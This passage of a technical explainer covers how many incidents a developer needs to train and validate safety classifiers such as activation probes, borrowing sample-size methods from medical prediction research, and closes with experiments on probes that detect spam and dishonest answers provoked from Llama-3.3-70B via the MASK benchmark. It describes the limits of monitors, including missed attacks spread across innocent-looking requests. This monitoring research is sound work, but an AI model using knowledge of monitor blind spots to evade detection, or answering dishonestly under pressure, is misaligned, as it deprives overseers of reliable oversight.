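For w = 0.1, the formula gives 246 incidents if the developer expects a recall of 80%, 139 for 90% and 73 for 95%. The figure of 73 is too low, because the formula relies on the bell curve, which fits badly near 100%. With exact intervals the developer needs about 100 incidents, since catching 95 of 100 gives an interval of 88.7% to 98.4%. Whittle and colleagues warn about this weakness. In one of their examples, they calculate that 19 events are enough for an expected recall of 98.8%, but a model that catches all 19 has an exact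 interval of 82% to 100%, nearly twice the intended width.

### Tests with no misses

A developer may only need to show that recall is above some minimum. The calculation that gave 29 and 59 incidents for setting a cautious threshold works here too, but the incidents now have to be new ones, because they test a threshold that is already fixed. A classifier with a recall of 90% or less, for example, would catch 29 out of 29 less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning, with a longer sum of probabilities, covers tests with one or two misses:

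| Claim, with 95% confidence | Incidents if none missed | If one missed | If two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Recall above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Recall above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

With 40 incidents and no misses, the developer can claim a recall above 92.8%. With two misses, the claim drops to 85%. (This is slightly higher than the 83.1% above because the whole 5% risk of error is now on one side.)

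Planning around the first column is risky. A classifier with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 incidents, so a developer who collects exactly 29 will usually fail to show that recall is above 90%, even though it is. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the developer needs about 180 incidents.

A useful shortcut for larger tests is that n cases without an error support an error rate below about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

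The rule also applies to false alarms. About 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm support a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Supporting a rate below 0.036%, the rate at which half the flags were right in the earlier self-harm example, takes about 8,300. Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised no false alarms in its synthetic test, but even 300 harmless prompts could only have supported a rate below 1%. Larger samples will normally contain some false alarms, but they can still be used to estimate the rate. For example, ten false alarms in 30,000 conversations give an interval of 0.016% to 0.061%.

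### What medical researchers recommend

Medical researchers call testing a finished model on new patients external validation. For years the usual advice was to include at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who did not. In *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, Moons, de Groot and colleagues (2014) repeat this minimum but note that the question was not well settled. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from one large dataset and concluded that validation needs at least 100 patients who had the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

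*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the minimum of 100 is meant for the AUC and the calibration slope, while the minimum of 200 is for calibration curves, which plot observed frequencies against predicted probabilities. The paper advises against relying on either number, because precision also depends on how widely a model's predictions are spread. It instead recommends choosing an acceptable interval width for each measure, calculating the sample size for each, and using the largest.

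*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to do this for a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. With 100 events, the interval for the AUC was 0.09 wide on average, which is fairly precise, but that for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily appear to have a slope of 0.8, which would suggest overfitting. The table compares these results with those of Riley and colleagues for a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate.

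| Measure | What it checks | Events, thrombosis model | Events, covid-19 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Ranking of patients | 85 | 149 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | Overall level of risk | 302 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | Whether predictions are too extreme | 531 | 408 |

The thrombosis model needs more events to estimate the slope partly because Snell and colleagues wanted an interval 0.2 wide, while Riley and colleagues accepted 0.3. In both studies the slope determines the sample size, and estimating it this precisely takes several times the old minimum of 100 events.

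Forty incidents are far too few to check whether predicted probabilities are accurate. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of the covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and assumed the model was perfectly calibrated. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed frequencies on the calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

The AUC, which doesn't depend on calibration, needs fewer incidents. An AUC of 0.90 measured on 40 incidents and 360 harmless records has an interval about 0.104 wide, according to a standard-error formula that Whittle and colleagues reproduce. Raising the number of harmless records to almost 40,000 narrows the interval only to 0.099. But the AUC averages over all thresholds, including many with more false alarms than a service could tolerate. The developer needs to know recall at the threshold in use. The old minimum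 of 100 events is about right for measuring that if recall is near 95%, though nobody derived it for this purpose.

With cross-validation, a developer can use every incident for both training and testing, in different rounds, so none has to be set aside only for testing. But with 40 incidents, the estimate of the classifier's reliability still rests on at most 40 test cases.

### Incidents that nobody caught

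These calculations assume that the test incidents are a random sample of harmful traffic, but the developer's list includes only incidents that somebody caught. Harmful conversations that an earlier filter could recognise are therefore overrepresented, and a new classifier will probably detect them easily too. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose quick test was positive, so sick patients whose quick test was negative are undercounted.

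Suppose an old filter catches half of all harmful conversations. Of the 40 known incidents, 36 came from the filter and 4 from user reports. The new classifier catches 95% of the conversations that the filter can catch and 50% of the others, so its true recall is 72.5%. But it will catch about 36 of the 40 known incidents, so its measured recall will be about 90%. Collecting more incidents from the same sources doesn't correct this error. With 4,000, the interval would be very narrow but still centred on about 90%.

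Drug-safety researchers face a similar problem, since doctors and patients report only some side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them before applying the rule of three.

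Labelling can introduce a related bias. Moons and colleagues describe studies in which the experts who decide whether a patient has a disease can see the measurements that the model uses, which usually makes the model look too accurate. The same could happen if reviewers see a classifier's score before they decide whether a conversation is harmful. This is easy to prevent by hiding the score.

**Random review.** The most direct remedy for verification bias is to have people read a random sample of the traffic that the classifier did not flag. Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of a million conversations and reviewers confirm that 300 of them are harmful. The reviewers then read 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged traffic, or almost 1,000 conversations, could be harmful, so recall could be as low as 23%. To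 show that recall is above 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 90,000 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one.

Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tests this approach, called stratified sampling, on a public dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The researchers built a keyword filter, hid the labels, and revealed them only for the comments they sampled. They compared ways of dividing comments into bins and choosing how many to label from each, then used the method to estimate the recall of content moderation on Reddit.

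In the example, the reviewers could take the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores and read 1,000 of them at random. If they find 6 harmful ones, the classifier missed an estimated 60 in this group, with an interval of 22 to 130. Recall is then about 83%, with an interval of 70% to 93%. But this assumes that the other 988,000 conversations contain no harm. If 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful, there are 99 more misses and recall is 65%. A random sample of 3,000 from this group would most likely contain none of the 99. Sorting the traffic with a different classifier from the one under test helps, because the harmful conversations that the tested classifier can't recognise all end up in its lowest-scoring group. Random review also depends on reviewers recognising harm, and they may not recognise attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.

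**Capture-recapture.** Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can do the same with two separate ways of finding incidents. Suppose the classifier found 32 incidents and user reports found 20, with 12 found by both, for a total of 40 known incidents. The classifier caught 12 of the 20 user-reported incidents, so its estimated recall is 60%. The estimated total is then 32 / 0.6, or about 53 incidents, of which about 13 remain undiscovered. Dividing 32 by the 40 known incidents would have given a recall of 80%.

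The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 user reports. The exact interval for 12 of 20 is 36% to 81%, which puts the total between the 40 known incidents and 89. The estimate also requires that the two methods work independently and cover the same period and traffic, and that the developer can tell when both have found the same incident. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If clumsy attackers are easier for both the classifier and users to notice, the overlap is too large and the estimated recall is too high. If the company bans every account the classifier catches before users can report it, the overlap is too small and the estimated recall is too low. The estimate also leaves out any attack that neither method could detect.

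### Machine labels

Human review is slow, so developers often have a strong language model, called a judge, label conversations instead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat a judge's labels as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. It proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate.

Treating a judge's labels as the truth fails badly when harm is rare, because most of the conversations the judge labels as harmful can be false alarms. A classifier with a true recall of 90% that doesn't share the judge's mistakes would appear to miss most attacks. A classifier that does share them would look much better, because its false alarms would count as caught attacks.

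Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use machine labels without trusting them. The judge labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is. To estimate the share of harmful conversations in some group,

estimate = average judge label on the unreviewed cases + average of (true label − judge label) on the reviewed cases.

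In the earlier example of 10,000 high-scoring unflagged conversations, reviewers found 6 harmful ones among 1,000, while the judge marked 18 of the same 1,000 as harmful, which is too high by 1.2 percentage points. The judge marked 2.0% of the other 9,000, and subtracting 1.2 points gives a corrected share of 0.8%, or 80 missed conversations instead of 60. The estimate rises because the reviewed sample happened to contain a smaller share of suspicious conversations than the rest of the group.

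A bad judge does not bias this estimate, but it can make the interval wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. The reviewed cases must come from the same population as the others, and the judge must not have learned from the reviewed cases. If it has, its errors on those cases will be unusually small and the interval too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. The standard intervals also rely on the bell curve, so with only 6 harmful cases in the sample they have the same weakness as the simple formula for recall.

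How many human labels can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that with random sampling and yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can reduce the number needed by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of cases. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case a judge saves at most half the human labels.

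To see why, suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a judge also makes 50 mistakes. At best, the judge objects to all 50 of the classifier's errors and to 50 correct answers. Half of its objections are then false, ρ² is 0.47, and adding the judge is equivalent to having 1.9 times as many human labels. In experiments on two language-model benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that this multiplier nearly always stayed below two and was often much lower. The main exception was when leading models judged a far weaker one.

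That exception matters for safety classifiers because a small activation probe has to run quickly and use little compute, while the judge can be a much larger model that reads the whole conversation. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the classifier, the limit rises from 2 to 20.

However, when harm is rare, a judge saves few human labels unless its false-positive rate is very low. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of unflagged traffic is harmful, and the true share is 1 in 1,000. If the judge recognises 95% of harmful conversations and mislabels 1% of harmless ones, ρ² is 0.08, so using the judge saves 8% of the human labels. Reducing its false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the saving to 46%. Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor guide to the saving, because a judge that called every conversation harmless would agree with them 99.9% of the time and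 save nothing. The developer should therefore estimate ρ before planning a smaller test. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the standard ones when the judge is uninformative.

A judge can be more useful for deciding which conversations people should read. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies this idea to updates, where the developer wants to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Cases where the two versions agree need no labels, because they cannot change the comparison. The judge picks out suspicious disagreements for human review, but every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected, so a poor judge wastes reviewers' time without invalidating the result.

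## Simulations and reviews from medicine: how far small-sample models overfit, and how to measure it

Medical statisticians have used simulations, where the true answer is known, to check both the sample-size rules and the usual remedies for overfitting. A developer with one real dataset doesn't know the true answer, but can still estimate overfitting by drawing new samples from that dataset.

### The evidence behind ten events per parameter

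Three well-known simulation studies tested the rule of 10 events per parameter, with conflicting results. One found no major problems at 10 or above. Another found severe problems mainly between two and four, which would make the rule too strict. The third found substantial problems even above 10. To find out why the results differed, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues ran new simulations in 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets in each (*No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, 2016).

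Much of the disagreement came from separation, in which some combination of features splits the training data perfectly and no finite coefficients fit best. Software then stops after a set number of steps and reports whatever large number it has reached. One scenario had four events, four non-events and a single feature with a true coefficient of 1.39. The average error in the coefficient ranged from 0.19 to 41.3, depending only on how the researchers detected separated datasets and whether they discarded them. The earlier teams had handled separated datasets in different ways. Discarding them also makes small samples look better than they are, because it removes the datasets in which the feature looked strongest. Firth's correction, a mild penalty that keeps coefficients finite, removed nearly all of the bias without discarding any datasets.

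That study was about coefficients, whereas a safety team mostly cares about predictions. van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (2019), simulated predictions in 4,032 scenarios with 5,000 datasets each. They varied the events per parameter from 3 to 50, along with the share of events, the number of features and the strength of the signal. For regression without a penalty, events per parameter explained only 43% of the variation in the squared error of the predicted probabilities (on a log scale). The number of records n, the share of events φ and the number of parameters p together explained 99%. Their results for the average absolute error amount to

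average error ≈ 0.62 × φ^0.31 × p^0.48 / n^0.53.

With 40 incidents, 360 harmless records and 10 parameters, the average error is about 3.8 percentage points, which is large when the average probability is 10%. Halving the error would take about 3.7 times as much data, or 148 incidents if the proportion of incidents stays the same. The researchers warn that nobody has validated the equation on other data and that it may fail outside the range they simulated, especially when events are very rare.

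The same three quantities predicted other aspects of performance less well. They explained about 70% of the variation in both the calibration slope and the AUC a model lost because its sample was small. Adding signal strength and the other design factors raised both figures above 80%. This supports Riley and colleagues' decision to make signal strength an input to their formula.

### The formula is too lenient at high AUC

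The formula relies on the approximation S = 1 − p/LR, which its inventors expected to hold only when the signal is modest. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024) tested the formula at AUCs from 0.65 to 0.90 in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*. In each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets of the size the formula gives for a shrinkage factor of 0.9, fitted a regression with 12 features (7 of them pure noise) to each, and measured the calibration slope on 100,000 new records.

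The average slope was close to the intended 0.9 for weak signals, but 0.82 or lower at an AUC of 0.90. To average 0.9, the training set had to be at least 20% larger than the formula's figure at an AUC of 0.80, 50% larger at 0.85 and 100% larger at 0.90. With the formula's sample sizes, the chance of a slope below 0.8 rose from about 10% for the weakest signals to about 60% for the strongest.

One of their examples uses figures from the Chagas disease model in the section on training, which has an AUC of 0.89. The shrinkage criterion gives a sample size of about 620 people. In simulations with that many people, the average slope was 0.80, and 52% of models had a slope below 0.8. An average slope of 0.9 required 1,310 people, of whom about 228 would have the disease.

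The corrected figure for this model is 9.5 events per parameter, which is close to the old rule only by coincidence. In the simulations, a model with an AUC of 0.85 needed 8 events per parameter when 10% of records were events and 19.4 when half were.

Safety classifiers often have AUCs of 0.90 or more, so the figures in the section on training are too low. A classifier with 10 parameters, an AUC of 0.90 and 10% positives needs at least 74 incidents, not 37. The developer with 40 incidents and a strong signal can use about 5 parameters, not 11. Pavlou and colleagues did not test AUCs above 0.90, but the error grew steadily as the AUC rose to that level, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop growing there.

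This correction applies to developers who want a good calibration slope. Developers who want a low average error in the predicted probabilities need less data when the signal is strong, probably because most true probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, where an error in the log odds barely changes the probability. In the Chagas example, 630 people were enough for an average error of 0.05, although the standard formula for that target gives 800.

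### Luck at the recommended size

A target for the average slope says little about the one classifier a developer will actually train. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, simulated models with 10 features, trained each on a sample of the recommended size and tested it on nearly a million new records. They did this 500 times in each of eight scenarios. In one of these, 20% of records were events and all 10 features carried some signal:

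| Method | Median calibration slope | Middle 95% of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.87 | 0.68 to 1.12 |
| One shrinkage factor for all coefficients, estimated by bootstrap | 0.98 | 0.75 to 1.32 |
| Lasso | 1.01 | 0.77 to 1.42 |
| Ridge | 1.02 | 0.79 to 1.42 |

(Lasso penalises large coefficients, as ridge does, but can set some of them to exactly zero, which drops those features.)

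A developer who followed the recommendation could therefore end up with a nearly perfect model or a badly overfitted one. A more cautious assumption about the signal raised the sample to 898 records with about 180 events. This narrowed the range for unpenalised regression, but it still ran from 0.77 to 1.12.

A developer who uses fewer features can still get a badly overfitted model by chance. Pavlou and colleagues held the average slope at 0.9 and the AUC at 0.70 while changing the number of features, so models with fewer features were trained on smaller samples. The share of models with a slope below 0.8 was 8% with 22 features and 21% with 4. A developer who cuts a classifier down to a handful of parameters because there are only 40 incidents can limit overfitting on average and still have a fair chance of getting a model that overfits badly.

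Martin and colleagues also used real records of 28,859 intensive-care patients, of whom 3,316 died in hospital. A model trained on all the patients had an estimated slope of 0.99 (interval 0.94–1.03). When they trained the same model on a random 2,590 patients, the recommended minimum, the estimate fell to 0.90 and the interval widened to 0.74–1.05. The AUC was 0.74 both times (interval 0.71–0.76 in the smaller sample), so ranking was affected much less than the slope.

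### What a penalty fixes

Penalties correct overfitting well on average. In the 2019 simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, ridge regression had the lowest prediction error and lost the least AUC, though it tended to overcorrect, leaving calibration slopes above 1. With 400 records, 100 events and 8 features, their equations give a root mean square error of 6.5 percentage points without a penalty and 5.3 with ridge. Regression without a penalty would need almost 50% more data to match ridge. Ridge's advantage shrinks as the sample grows.

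The trouble, as in the pre-eclampsia simulations described earlier, is that developers have to choose the strength of the penalty on the same small sample, usually by cross-validation. In the simulations by Martin and colleagues, the slopes of ridge and lasso models were usually spread slightly further from 1 than those of unpenalised models, even though their median was better. More worryingly, two earlier studies they cite found that the estimated penalty tends to be lightest in the samples where it should be heaviest, probably because a sample with strong accidental patterns looks like one with a strong signal.

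Repeating the cross-validation 100 times with different random divisions made the chosen penalty more stable. Shrinking all coefficients by one factor, estimated by bootstrap, gave slopes consistently closer to 1 than those of unpenalised regression. The common one-standard-error rule, which picks a heavier penalty than cross-validation suggests, shrank the coefficients too much. In the sample of 2,590 intensive-care patients, it gave ridge regression a slope of 1.83, which means the predicted risks were much too close to the average.

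Dropping features that don't look statistically significant is a worse remedy. Van Smeden and colleagues found that it generally increased prediction error compared with keeping all of them, even when half of the features were noise and there were 50 events per parameter. With few events, the significance test is unreliable, so it discards useful features and keeps others that look significant only by chance.

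Martin and colleagues conclude that developers should use penalties on samples that already meet the minimum size. A safety team with a probe of 4,096 coefficients can't follow this advice, since it needs a penalty to get a finite answer at all. The medical simulations also provide little evidence about how such a probe behaves, because they had between 4 and 30 features. With that few features, all the methods tested ranked patients almost equally well. With thousands, the penalty largely determines which direction in the data the probe uses, so it can change the ranking greatly.

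### Flexible methods

Regression can only add up weighted features. Random forests, support vector machines and neural networks can also learn thresholds and combinations of features, so they have more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared these three methods with logistic regression and single decision trees on data from patients with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury or minor head injury.

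They copied each patient 6 to 20 times to make a large artificial population. They fitted each of the five methods to it and used each fitted model to generate a new set of outcomes, so that every method would be trained at least once on outcomes generated by its own kind of model. Then they trained all five on samples of growing size and recorded when the optimism in AUC fell below 0.01. Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable, though in the cancer data it needed 55 or more. Random forests, support vector machines and neural networks often still had optimism above 0.01 with more than 200 events per variable. In the cancer data, a random forest needed 850 events per variable when another forest had generated the outcomes, and never got below 0.01 when any other method had generated them.

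A forest can have high optimism simply because it memorises its training data and scores almost perfectly there. On new data, the forests ranked patients about as well as regression did. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a flexible model's score on its own training set, but weaker evidence that flexible models make worse predictions. The copying may also have inflated the flexible models' validation scores, since copies of one patient could land in both the training and the validation half.

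The figure of 200 events per variable doesn't apply to a safety classifier made by fine-tuning a language model, because the neural networks in this study weren't pretrained.

### The bootstrap correction

A developer who can't trust the training score and can't spare incidents for a test can estimate the optimism and subtract it. The usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of a new sample by drawing records at random from the existing one. Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, describe the version that medical researchers commonly recommend. For a classifier trained on 40 incidents and 360 harmless records, it works like this:

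1. Train the classifier on all 400 records and measure its AUC on the same records. Suppose this apparent AUC is 0.97.
2. Draw 400 records at random from the 400, putting each one back after drawing it. Some records will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Train a new classifier on this bootstrap sample, repeating every step of the original procedure.
4. Measure the new classifier's AUC on the bootstrap sample, say 0.98, and on the original 400 records, say 0.91. The difference, 0.07, is one estimate of the optimism.
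5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times and average the differences. Suppose the average is 0.06.
6. Subtract the average from the apparent AUC. The corrected AUC is 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91.

The original data stand in for the population, and each bootstrap sample for a dataset that someone might have collected from it. The result applies to the classifier from step 1, which was trained on all 40 incidents. The same loop can correct other measures, such as recall at a fixed false-positive rate, as long as step 3 includes choosing the threshold. The developer can also use it to estimate the shrinkage factor, by measuring each bootstrap classifier's calibration slope on the original records and averaging the slopes.

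Martin and colleagues also recommend plotting the spread of the 200 differences, along with the penalty chosen in each round. If the penalty varies widely between bootstrap samples, a different set of 40 incidents would probably have produced quite a different classifier.

The correction tends to be too small when the sample is small. Christodoulou and colleagues compared the corrected AUC with the true performance on thousands of held-back patients. The corrected AUC was somewhat too high on average at their smallest sample sizes, but the difference almost disappeared as the samples grew.

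For activation probes the error can be much larger, because each bootstrap classifier was trained on about 63% of the records that step 4 tests it on. For example, a probe might rank all its training records perfectly but have an AUC of 0.85 on new ones. The bootstrap probe will have been trained on both records in about 40% of the harmful-harmless pairs in the original data, and will rank those pairs correctly. Even if its AUC on the other pairs is only 0.85, the corrected AUC will be 0.91. A developer whose probe separates the training data perfectly should instead test each bootstrap classifier only on the records left out of its sample, or use cross-validation.

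### One split or many

The simplest alternative is to set some incidents aside at random and test on them once. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) examined 119 published models in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*. Of these, 45% came from studies that split their data, using 69% for training on average. Random splitting was also the most common method among the models reviewed in *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health* (Senior, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2021).

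With 40 incidents, a 70/30 split leaves 28 for training and 12 for testing. If the signal is weak and the classifier has 10 parameters, the formula of Riley and colleagues puts the expected shrinkage factor at 0.68 with 28 incidents, compared with 0.75 with all 40. The split weakens testing more than training. An AUC of 0.90 measured on 12 incidents and 108 harmless records has an interval about 0.19 wide, nearly twice as wide as with the full set. If the classifier catches 11 of the 12 incidents, the interval for its true recall runs from 62% to 99.8%. The result also depends on which 12 incidents end up in the test set, so a developer who tries several splits can nearly always find one that makes the classifier look good.

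Cross-validation wastes less data. In the tenfold version, the developer divides the incidents into ten groups of four, trains on 36, tests on the other four, and repeats this until every incident has been tested once. No classifier scores an incident it trained on. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each classifier trains on 36 incidents, while the final one will train on 40. Four incidents are far too few to estimate a calibration slope, so the developer has to pool the predictions from all ten rounds before estimating it. The result still depends somewhat on how the incidents are grouped, which is a reason to repeat the process with different groupings and average the results.

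Christodoulou and colleagues prefer the bootstrap, citing, among other work, a 2001 comparison of validation methods by Ewout Steyerberg, Frank Harrell and colleagues. The bootstrap makes sense for regressions with ten or twenty parameters, but repeated cross-validation is safer for a probe with thousands, because it never tests a classifier on its own training records.

With either method, the estimate is still based on only 40 incidents. Variants of the same incident have to stay together in every train-test split, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training data.

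### Repeating every choice inside each resample

Developers most often go wrong in step 3 of the bootstrap procedure, by making some choices on the full dataset and then resampling only the final fit. This can make pure noise look predictive. Suppose a model supplies 4,096 independent features unrelated to harm. A developer compares the 40 incidents with the 360 harmless records, keeps the 20 features that differ most between the two groups, and adds them into a score, with signs chosen so that incidents score higher. By chance alone, each of those 20 features will differ by about half a standard deviation, and the score will have an AUC of about 0.95.

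If the developer now cross-validates this score, the AUC will still be about 0.95, because the four incidents left out in each round had already helped to choose the features. If the developer instead chooses the 20 features again in every round, using only the 36 incidents in the training part, the cross-validated AUC falls to about 0.5, the true value.

The same applies to any choice that depends on the labels. For an activation probe, these choices include which layer of the language model to read, how to combine the tokens of a conversation, how strong to make the penalty and where to set the threshold. For this reason, Martin and colleagues chose the penalty again in every bootstrap sample.

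With cross-validation, repeating the choices requires one loop inside another. In each of the ten outer rounds, the developer divides the 36 training incidents into nine groups of four and compares the candidate settings by cross-validation on those groups. The developer then trains with the best setting on all 36 and tests on the remaining four. With 10 candidate penalties this takes 910 fits, which requires little compute for a probe that reads stored activations but a lot for a fine-tuned language model. The ten rounds may pick different penalties, which is fine because the procedure tests the method of choosing a penalty rather than any particular penalty.

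A developer can also avoid the problem by fixing all the settings before looking at the incidents, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with their probes. If a researcher instead reads the missed incidents, rewrites a classifier's instructions and tries again, a computer can't repeat that judgement on 200 different samples. The researcher can then measure the optimism only by testing the classifier on incidents they haven't seen.

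### Learning curves as a stopping rule

Incidents usually arrive a few at a time, so the developer can also retrain after each batch and watch whether the classifier is still improving. A learning curve plots performance against the number of cases, and Christodoulou and colleagues turned it into a rule for when to stop collecting data. The developer fixes the modelling procedure in advance, trains on a first batch, estimates the calibration slope and the optimism by bootstrap, then adds another batch and repeats. Collection stops when the slope is at least 0.9 and the optimism in AUC is at most 0.02 at two consecutive checks. Requiring two checks makes it less likely that collection stops too early because of one lucky batch.

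They tested the rule by replaying two existing datasets 500 times in random order, starting with 100 patients and adding 50 at a time:

| | Ovarian cancer | Coronary artery disease |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 | 12 |
| AUC | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |
| Patients by the rule of 10 events per parameter | 215 | 276 |
| Patients by the formula of Riley and colleagues | 314 | 669 |
| Patients when the rule said stop (median) | 450 | 850 |
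| Patients if optimism had to be 0.01 or less (median) | 500 | 1,500 |

Stopping at 10 events per parameter would have left median slopes of about 0.81 and 0.77. The formula came much closer, but in both cases it gave a smaller sample size than the stopping rule, partly because the rule requires two good checks in a row. With Firth's correction, recruitment for the ovarian cancer model could stop at 250 patients instead of 450, while the coronary model still needed 750. A slightly better method of fitting can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed when the signal is strong, but it makes very little difference when the signal is weak.

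The ovarian cancer model is the closer match to a safety classifier because of its AUC. It had about 33 events at the first check and needed roughly 150 to meet the stopping rule. The developer with 40 incidents is therefore near the start of such a curve, where estimates vary most between samples. A single rise or dip there means little, but the developer can still start recording the curve, for example by retraining after every ten new incidents.

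If the curve shows that the corrected AUC is still climbing, more incidents will probably help. If it has levelled off below what the service needs, more incidents of the same sort won't help much, and the team should look for better features or a stronger underlying model. For teams with a backlog of old cases that take a lot of work to prepare, Christodoulou and colleagues suggest starting with the most recent cases and working backward until the rule is met, so that any cases left out are the oldest. The same approach would suit a safety team that has to verify old reports of misuse by hand, since attackers' methods change.

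### What published models do

Most medical researchers don't apply these sample-size methods. Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 119 models built with logistic regression and published in July 2020, about 16 months after Riley and colleagues published their formula. Only nine of the studies (8%) gave any reason for their sample size, and four of those relied on the rule of 10. The reviewers could calculate the minimum sample size for 94 models, and 69 of these (73%) fell short of it. The median requirement was 211 events, and the median shortfall was 75.

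Splitting the data explains only a little of the shortfall. If every team had trained on all its data, the median shortfall would still have been 63 events. The true shortfall is probably larger than the review found, because the reviewers had to count the smallest number of parameters consistent with each paper and used a formula that requires too few events at high AUC. The median corrected AUC among these models was 0.84, well inside the range where Pavlou and colleagues found this problem.

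Models that met the minimum sample size had a median AUC of 0.84, and those that fell short had 0.83, so a reader could not have identified the undersized models from their reported AUCs. Some of these AUCs were calculated on the training data without correcting for overfitting, and small samples inflate such figures. Only 37% of the studies showed a calibration plot, which would have made overfitting easier to see.

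Other reviews found much the same. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, an older review, found that 77% of the studies gave no reason for their sample size. Senior and colleagues found 52 new models for child and adolescent mental health, of which 16 clearly had at least 10 events per parameter. They could not recommend any of the 52 for clinical use.

Recent papers show that researchers who consider sample size can still go wrong. *Prediction of revision adenoidectomy in pediatric patients* correctly cites Pavlou and colleagues for the point that models with a high AUC need more data than the formula gives. It then concludes that the formula doesn't apply and goes back to 10 events per parameter, which may well be too few. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable, but the rule is ten events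 per variable. It ended up with 115 patients but only 18 events for six variables, and calls its model exploratory.

*Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* is the closest match to the running example, with 97 patients and 41 events. Its researchers used the formula with three parameters and an AUC of 0.70, and calculated that they needed 119 patients and at least 50 events. Even that figure is too low if they tried other predictors first, because they counted only the three in the final model.

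## Experiments with a handful of real positives

In work first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with thousands of coefficients on between 1 and 150 positive examples. They concluded that very few positives may be enough for a useful probe if negatives are abundant. By contrast, the formula in the section on training implies that 40 incidents are far too few for a probe of this size.

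### From one positive to 150

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, probes on the internal states of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, were meant to detect real spam among emails from the Enron company's archive. The training set had 1,750 ordinary emails. In the second task, probes were meant to detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, with 340 honest answers as negatives. The dishonest answers were provoked for research, using questions from a benchmark called MASK. It uses a neutral question (when was the Eiffel Tower completed?) to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to agree with a wrong answer.

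Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 probes of four types:

- A linear probe gives one weight to each number in the model's internal state.
- A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with 1,024 features that a separate network has extracted from that state.
- A cosine-similarity probe averages the positives, averages the negatives, and scores a new text by which average it resembles more.
- An attention probe also learns which tokens of the text matter most.

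The first three types need one set of numbers per text, so each came in four versions that combined the tokens differently.

The main comparison was between training on all the negatives and training on only as many negatives as positives. The table gives the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. The text-message rows are for spam probes trained on email.

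| Test | Gain with 1 to 10 positives | Gain with 50 to 150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam, AUC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Email spam, recall | +9.3 points | +1.5 points |
| Honesty, AUC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Honesty, recall | +3.4 points | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam, AUC | +0.012 | −0.011 |
| Text-message spam, recall | −3.1 points | −5.9 points |

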